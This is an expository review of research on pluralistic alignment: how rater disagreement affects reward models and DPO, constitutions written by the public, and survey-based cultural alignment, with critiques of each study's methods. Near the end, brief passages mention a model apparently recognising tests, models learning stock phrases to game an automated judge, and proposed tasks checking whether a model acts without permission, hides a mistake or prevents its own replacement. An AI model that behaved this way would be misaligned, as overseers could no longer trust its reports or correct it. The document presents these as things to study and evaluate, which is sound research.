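One remedy is to record which choices came from the same person, using a number instead of a name. In the example above, a rater who finds the reply offensive will reject it again if asked, while in the other population one choice doesn't help predict the next. Shirali and colleagues show that two choices from each rater are enough to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and they use this estimate to make an approximate correction to DPO. Linked records need more protection than unlinked ones, since a long series of choices can reveal someone's religion or politics.

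With more information, DPO can find exactly the model with the best average reward. The developer collects a choice from every type of rater on every pair, then trains only on the pairs where all the types agree. Suppose one group chooses the firm reply 90% of the time and another chooses it 20% of the time. Both choose it 18% of the time, and both choose the accommodating reply 8% of the time. The logarithm of 18/8 is 0.81, which is the sum of the two groups' reward differences (2.20 and −1.39). Half of that is the average. But Shirali and colleagues also proved that with more than three types, every exact method of this kind has to discard the disagreements, so the developer would pay for many ratings it couldn't use.

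Training *separate reward models* for each group uses all the ratings. The developer can then train one assistant on an average of the models' scores, weighting each group as seems fair. However, each reward model learns from less data, and someone has to define the groups. Because demographics predict individual choices poorly, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped raters by their choices instead. They took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and divided them into two groups. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 52.1% of the choices held back for testing, and the two groups' own models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three did barely better than chance, so this small experiment gives little support to the method.

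A developer can also maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes. This comes from an egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Suppose each group gets a reward of 2.2 from its preferred reply about the mother-in-law and 0 from the other. The worst-off group then does best when the model gives each reply half the time. This protects a minority of any size, but it gives a group of 3% as much influence as the other 97%.

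The method also needs the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, which comparisons can't provide. Adding 10 to all of the minority's rewards wouldn't change any of its choices, but the majority would then always count as worse off, so the model would nearly always give the firm reply. Shirali and colleagues rule out the worst-off rule for this reason. Asking raters to score replies from 0 to 10 would provide a common scale only if a 3 means the same to everyone.

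*MPO* (2025) describes the training as unstable and resource-intensive because it requires several reward models and reinforcement learning. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method stays fair when the minority contributes little data, and proposes letting the groups' reward models share some of what they learn.

The remaining remedy is to use several reward models instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 66% of people prefer the firm reply, about 66% of the reward models should score it higher, and the same should hold for every other pair. The method doesn't require information about who the raters are, but it works best when several people rate the same pair, as they did for some of Community Alignment's prompts.

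Finding a set of reward models that exactly matches how raters split is computationally hard, even in a very simple case. An approximate match is more practical because the number of models needed depends on how much error the developer accepts, not on the number of raters. Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time, training each new one on the errors that remain. Their sets matched the raters' splits better than the best possible single reward could.

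The developer then trains a separate assistant with each reward model and has to decide how the system should answer. It could show the user several replies or merge them into one, which would suit the mother-in-law question. It could choose the assistant that best fits what the user has said about herself. Or it could pick an assistant at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This preserves the range of views across many users but can give two people with the same problem different advice for no reason either could see.

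A set of reward models that matches public opinion will also match its prejudices. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often and still match the raters fairly well. But a reward model that is ordinary on most subjects but favours demeaning replies about one ethnic group could pass that check.

### Marking contested answers

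A method that takes less compute uses a single reward model that gives each answer a range of rewards, which is wide when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. With a model that gave ranges, this fell to 13% when the researchers scored each reply by the bottom of its range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness also fell slightly, from 68% to 66%.

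That is good evidence for harm avoidance, but a cautious score could make it harder to represent people's views. The firm and accommodating replies would each upset some raters, so both would have a wide range of ratings, and the vague reply might get the highest score.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, trained a reward model to score two answers further apart when people would agree on which is better. On requests with several good answers, the correlation between its scores and estimates of public preference rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But the judgments used to measure agreement came from a Llama model, and simulated raters tend to understate how much people disagree. The test also had only 150 examples.

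### Signal or noise

These methods are worth the effort only if the disagreement follows a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Developers have often assumed that disagreement is random and trained on the majority's choice.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked this assumption in two datasets in which several people had rated each pair. Raters disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements to find causes. Length was a factor in 38% of them in one dataset and 44% in the other, and format in 20% and 32%. Ambiguous requests were a factor in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers, which raters can miss or judge differently, in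 14% and 24%.

Most of these disagreements weren't random errors, but many weren't about values either. A developer could preserve all of them and still learn mainly about formatting preferences, such as whether people like bullet points. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between a standard reward model's scores for two answers was about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual rating.

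Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and may give a different answer a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

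The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to having no real preference and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. This division is partly circular, because they separated the two by whether the exchange gave people anything to have a view about. But the "Hello" ratings are hard to explain as a moral disagreement.

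Asking raters the same question twice can show whether they disagree with each other or are individually unsure. Suppose again that 66% of choices went to the firm reply. If the raters belong to the two groups described earlier, each has a 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% chance of giving the same answer twice. If instead every rater is unsure and chooses the firm reply 66% of the time, the chance is 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%. If the choices are split evenly, the figures are 82% and 50%, so the developer can tell a divided population from an indifferent one even though both give a reward difference of zero.

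The developer should leave time between the two questions so that raters don't simply remember their answer. They should swap the order of the replies, because a rater who always picks the one on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Rewording the question also helps. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, people's scores for two versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

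Removing inconsistent raters risks removing a point of view as well. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this gap as a bias that inconsistency adds to the data. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict raters over more permissive ones. The researchers also haven't tested whether filtering produces a better reward model.

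Even consistent raters may disagree because, as Coyne warned, they read a vague word such as "helpful" differently. Asking raters for their reasons would reveal this. It might also show that those who chose the firm reply had imagined a healthy woman of 60, while the others had imagined someone who couldn't live alone. Adding the woman's age and health to the request could then settle much of the disagreement.

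An assistant could ask the user for those details, but automated scoring may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade replies to unclear requests out of 10. Replies that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.5, compared with 6.9 for replies that asked what the user meant.

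## What models trained on broader feedback do differently

A developer who has recruited varied raters and combined their answers still has to check whether the trained model is better. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings from different groups of people and tried several ways of handling disagreement. Their experiment is informative, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that inclusive methods make models safer.

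### How groups rated the same replies

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, many of them hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A small model without safety training wrote the replies. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the replies differed in values as well as style.

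Participants scored 1,761 replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each reply, and for any given quality they disagreed on the score for about 85% of the replies.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. This is a difference in odds, and the gap is smaller than it sounds. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, a man with the same other characteristics would have a chance of about 45%. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for white ones. Starting from 50%, those figures become 56% and 59%. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but that is the figure for sensitivity.)

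Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Comparing two Western countries is a weak test of national differences, but a developer who recruits in both can't assume that the second country adds much variety.

People also disagreed within each group. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns a compromise between women who often disagree.

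### Training on one group at a time

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using versions without the usual safety training. They paired better-rated replies with worse-rated ones and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. For each comparison, the two groups contributed equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each showed emotional awareness.

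Who rates the training data can affect how a model behaves. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models.

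It is less clear that the higher-scoring models were better. Black and conservative participants had been more willing to call a reply emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. These participants may have rated most replies highly, so that their ratings trained the models less strongly to favor the warmest ones. Or they may value a different kind of reply, and GPT-4o-mini may score replies more as white liberals would. Asking Black and conservative participants to rate the trained models' answers would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers used only automated scores.

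The effects were also limited to the quality the raters had judged. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness, and training on the emotional-awareness ratings of liberals or white participants made no significant difference to toxicity. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison between white and Black participants can have used at most 690 ratings from each group. It shows that a model can pick up a group difference from little data, but another sample of that size might have given a rather different result.

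### Why keeping every rating worked best

For the claim about safety, Ali and colleagues rely most on their test of aggregation rules. They trained models on the same participants' toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with the models before fine-tuning. They don't report how large each training set was, but the numbers of ratings and replies give a rough idea:

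| Rule | Labels available, approximately | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which everyone agreed | 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote and about six times as much as requiring full agreement. The researchers take this as evidence that disagreement carries information about safety. But requiring full agreement left perhaps a twentieth as many labels, so its poor result may largely reflect a lack of data.

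Averaging is harder to fit into their explanation. It hides disagreement by giving each reply a single label, yet it achieved 95% of the best result with about a third as many labels. Majority vote used as many labels as averaging and did much worse. With only three raters and five possible scores, there is often no majority. If three people score a reply's toxicity at 2, 4 and 5, majority vote picks one of the three at random, while the average rounds to 4. This is probably why majority vote did hardly better than taking one person's rating.

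A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels out some of the randomness in individual ratings. With three independent raters, the random error in the average is about 58% as large as in one rating. If so, averaging helped because much of the disagreement was noise, which is nearly the opposite of what Ali and colleagues conclude. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a developer could test them by repeating the comparison with ten or more raters per reply, so that majority vote would seldom depend on a random tie-break.

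Toxicity also fell more when the rating scale had more points, by 0.242 with five, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by converting the original ratings, and the two-point version dropped all neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

The training method made a larger difference than the raters' gender. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020. The gap between the two methods is about four times the gap between training on women's ratings and on men's.

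### Whether inclusion made the models safer

All five aggregation rules used the same participants, so comparing them shows only how to use a mixed pool. The experiments on groups compare one uniform pool with another. The study doesn't compare a mixed pool with a uniform pool of the same size, which is necessary to test the claim about inclusion.

The results on groups suggest that training on women's ratings alone would give the lowest toxicity score. If the effects of men's and women's ratings average out, a model trained on an equal mix would score about 0.017 higher. The difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if a more inclusive pool of raters made models safer.

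Mixing could still help if each group notices harms that the others miss. For example, a reply to the woman with the mother-in-law might contain an insult that only people from one region would recognise. But if one person in three rates it 5 for toxicity and the others rate it 1, the average rounds to 2, which hides the high rating. A developer could instead send any reply that someone finds strongly toxic to a second set of raters. This would make better use of a varied pool but produce more false alarms.

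The experiment measures harm avoidance on prompts about gender. Emotional awareness is closer to what users want from a reply, but the test has no tasks in which a model could pursue the wrong goal. The researchers also didn't compare the models' answers with the range of opinion in either country. The models started without safety training, so there was a lot of obvious toxicity to remove. An assistant that already avoids insults might improve much less.

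### A constitution written by the public

Members of the public can also propose the rules that a model learns from. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults to do this. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company could not include it. The sample also left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.

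Participants wrote statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, without using their demographics. Each statement's score was:

score = share of group A expected to agree × share of group B expected to agree

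A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74, and one that 95% of one group and 50% of the other support scores 0.48. The team took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest score among the statements they included was about 0.72.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a group that votes differently on many subjects, because its opposition can block a popular statement. It does little for a minority scattered across both groups. If 95% of each group support a rule that harms the remaining 5%, the rule scores 0.90 and passes easily. The formula also excludes divisive statements, which might include a principle about what grown children owe their parents. The model would then have to rely on its other training when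 the woman asks about her mother-in-law.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, easily understood answers and adapting to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it listed bad behaviour. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds, so differences between the models should come from the constitutions.

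The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test, which uses questions that can't be answered from the text provided. For instance, the text might mention an old man and a young man, followed by a question about which one is forgetful. Disability was among the categories that improved most, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

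Human raters found little difference between the models. Their helpfulness scores were nearly equal. On the other scale, Anthropic's model scored 22 points higher, enough to win about 53% of comparisons, and the difference was barely significant. The paper labels this scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't certain which model did better on it.

The public model represented people's views slightly less well. On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, it scored two to three points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the public's request for impartiality.

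The participants apparently wanted an assistant that doesn't share its opinions. Developers who ask whether a model represents a population therefore need to distinguish the views people hold from how they want an assistant to behave.

The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's principles, a gap *C3AI* (2025) also notes, but they did find suggestive examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model's lower bias and its answers in these examples fit the wording of the public constitution. But a small group of Anthropic employees could have written the same principles, so the experiment doesn't show that consulting a thousand people was necessary. To test that, the team could put a small, uniform group through the same process and train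 a third model on the resulting principles.

### Harms that only local people recognise

Varied contributors may be most useful for finding harmful requests that outsiders would miss. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language. The speakers also labeled each prompt "global" if people everywhere would see the harm and "local" if not. A Spanish prompt about how many laundry pods it would take to kill oneself is global, while a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't go to school is local, because a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group with little access to education.

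The researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, took 50 global and 50 local prompts from each of six languages. One of the company's models rewrote these to create more prompts, and two models answered them. GPT-4 then chose the better answer in each pair. In the main experiment, these safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest covered ordinary requests.

Training on example answers alone cut the share of harmful replies by 56.6% compared with the starting model. Training on example answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO) cut it by 54.7%, and the resulting model beat the starting model on 71% of general requests. Harmful replies fell by at least 37% in every language tested.

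Aakanksha and colleagues also trained models on one kind of harm at a time. Training only on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8%, 11.6 points more than training only on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced local harms, but by less. A plausible reason is that local prompts are less obviously harmful, so a model has to learn more than a list of dangerous words.

This is the best evidence here that culturally specific content can improve harm avoidance beyond the culture it came from. It supports using varied writers more than varied raters, because GPT-4 supplied all the preferences. GPT-4 also labeled which replies were harmful in the final test. The researchers checked those labels against people's judgments, but a model trained on GPT-4's preferences still has an advantage when GPT-4 also grades it. If GPT-4 failed to flag a local insult in both training and testing,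 the score would not show it.

### Checking a company's rules against public opinion

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated process turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, some of which OpenAI adopted.

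The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the participants agreed with one another. It also depends on how the reasoning model applies the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from human preferences, so its judgments may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

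The exercise checked whether OpenAI's rules represented public wishes and found specific places where they didn't. It wasn't a training experiment, so it provides no evidence that any model became less harmful or followed the revised rules more closely. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI's staff decided which changes to make.

### Training on a country's survey answers

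A developer who wants a model to represent a country's views can use existing opinion surveys instead of new raters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as training models towards national distributions. If 70% of a country's respondents agree that grown children have a duty to look after their parents, the developer can train the model until its probability of choosing "agree" is close to 70%.

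A model that answers the survey correctly might still give the woman with the mother-in-law the same advice as before. Developers can try to avoid this by turning survey answers into everyday requests. A language model writes two replies to the woman, one that fits a respondent's stated values and one that conflicts with them, and the developer trains on the pair. This connects the survey to the model's advice, but it relies on the language model's predictions of what a Brazilian or Japanese respondent would want. As Wang and colleagues found with simulated raters, such predictions are often less varied than the views of the people they describe.

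National averages also hide disagreements within a country, so some newer datasets use combinations of demographic traits instead of nationality alone. This helps when the traits predict opinion, but for most judgments they predict it poorly.

Researchers mostly measure success by asking the trained models more survey questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, tests models on 2,088 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys, with answers from many countries. Its second test is a selection of the health and environment questions from the first. If developers train and test on the same surveys, a high score may show only that the model has learned how people answer those surveys. They should at least keep whole subjects, such as all questions about the family, out of the training data and use them for testing.

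A low average error can also be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered tightly near the middle of nearly every scale. Suppose three countries have true scores of 40, 50 and 60. A model that answers 50 for all three has an average error of 6.7, even though it has learned no difference between them. A model that answers 50, 60 and 70 has a higher average error, 10, despite getting the differences exactly right. Researchers should therefore report whether training moved the answers for different countries apart in the right order, as well as whether it reduced the error.

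### When the test changes the answer

All these survey results assume that a model has fairly stable views to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this by giving five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. It varied only whether the options ran from agreement to disagreement or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option.

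Changes in a question's format, such as reversing the list of options, should not affect an opinion, but they shifted every model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. A developer could therefore make a model look more Japanese or more Nigerian by reversing the options. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Researchers can easily check this by asking each question in several formats, since an improvement that appears in only one format has little value.

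The number of options also affects the results. Khan and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study in which models chose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The earlier study's main findings did not hold once models could say they were indifferent. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with a country on some cultural dimensions poorly predicted its agreement on others, so a test about religion can't replace one about family duties.

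Automated judges cause a different problem because their mistakes can distort comparisons between models. If a judge wrongly classifies 15% of answers, whichever model wrote them, a real difference of seven percentage points in emotional awareness would show up as 4.9 points, because random mistakes make the models look more alike. A systematic preference is worse because it can create a difference that isn't there. If the judge gives credit for phrases like "I understand how you feel", a model can raise its score by learning to use them.

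Ali and colleagues had two experts check GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers, and the average agreement was 85%. This shows that the scores aren't arbitrary, but the check is too small to reveal whether GPT-4o-mini favours one group's idea of a warm or offensive reply. Their comparison between groups depends on whether it does. A better check would have raters from every group judge several hundred answers, and look for groups whose ratings GPT-4o-mini predicts badly.

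Another weakness of behavioural tests is that capable models may recognise them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. After each test, researchers can ask the models how likely the situation was to be artificial. If two models differ overall but not in the situations both rated as probably real, the difference is poor evidence about ordinary use. These ratings may be unreliable, so tests based on routine work are still necessary.

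### The experiment that is missing

To find out whether more varied raters improve a model, researchers would have to change only the raters. They could recruit one pool of 1,000 people balanced by age, gender, ethnicity, politics and country, and several uniform pools of the same size, such as young Americans or older Indians. They would need several uniform pools because a model trained on feedback from only one might do badly for reasons peculiar to that group.

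Everyone would rate the same replies to the same prompts, with the same number of raters per reply. The replies would have to differ in the values they express, as Zhang and colleagues showed. For the woman's request, they might include a firm refusal, a plan for living together, and an offer to find care nearby. The researchers would then use one aggregation rule for all the pools and check that each training set has the same number of pairs. They might repeat the comparison with a second rule, in case averaging hides what a varied pool adds.

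Chance differences between pools could easily look like an effect of diversity, as PRISM's random samples showed. The researchers would therefore need to draw several pools of each kind and train a model on each pool. If models trained on two mixed pools differ from each other as much as they differ from models trained on uniform pools, diversity hasn't made a measurable difference.

People who took no part in the training would judge the models' answers without knowing which model they were using. These judges should come from every group, including those missing from the uniform pools. The researchers would need about 800 independent comparisons from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting that it prefers one model 55% of the time instead of 50%. They should report each group's result separately, since PRISM's all-white pools showed how an average can mislead.

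The judges could also rate criteria for a good answer, which would help to explain why a group preferred one model. OpenAI had participants do this in a follow-up to its collective alignment study. Ratings were positive for things the model should do and negative for things it should avoid, with a number up to 10 showing how much the participant cared.

Researchers could do part of this with existing data. Some prompts in the Community Alignment dataset have at least ten raters, so researchers could draw mixed and uniform pools from those raters and hold out others for testing. The pools would be small and the prompts would cover everyday subjects, but the comparison would cost far less than recruiting thousands of new people.

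Each sense of alignment needs its own test. To test harm avoidance, researchers could use harmful prompts written by people in each country and similarly worded harmless ones. To test representation of views, they could compare the range of the model's answers with the range of people's opinions on subjects left out of training. They should also ask people whether they want the assistant to reflect that range of opinions or stay neutral.

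Testing for intended conduct requires tasks in which the model can act, such as arranging care for a mother-in-law using a simulated family's email and calendar. The researchers would record whether the model signs her up for care without permission or hides a mistake. Other tasks would have higher stakes, such as one in which the model could prevent its own replacement.

Broader ratings of everyday replies might not help much with these tasks, since Tice and colleagues saw much less improvement from stories than from documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers could therefore train two versions of each pool's model, one on everyday prompts alone and one with some of those prompts replaced by high-stakes decisions. If both pools' models improve equally when the prompts change, the choice of situations matters more than the choice of raters. If the mixed pool's model improves more,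 the varied raters added something beyond the new situations.
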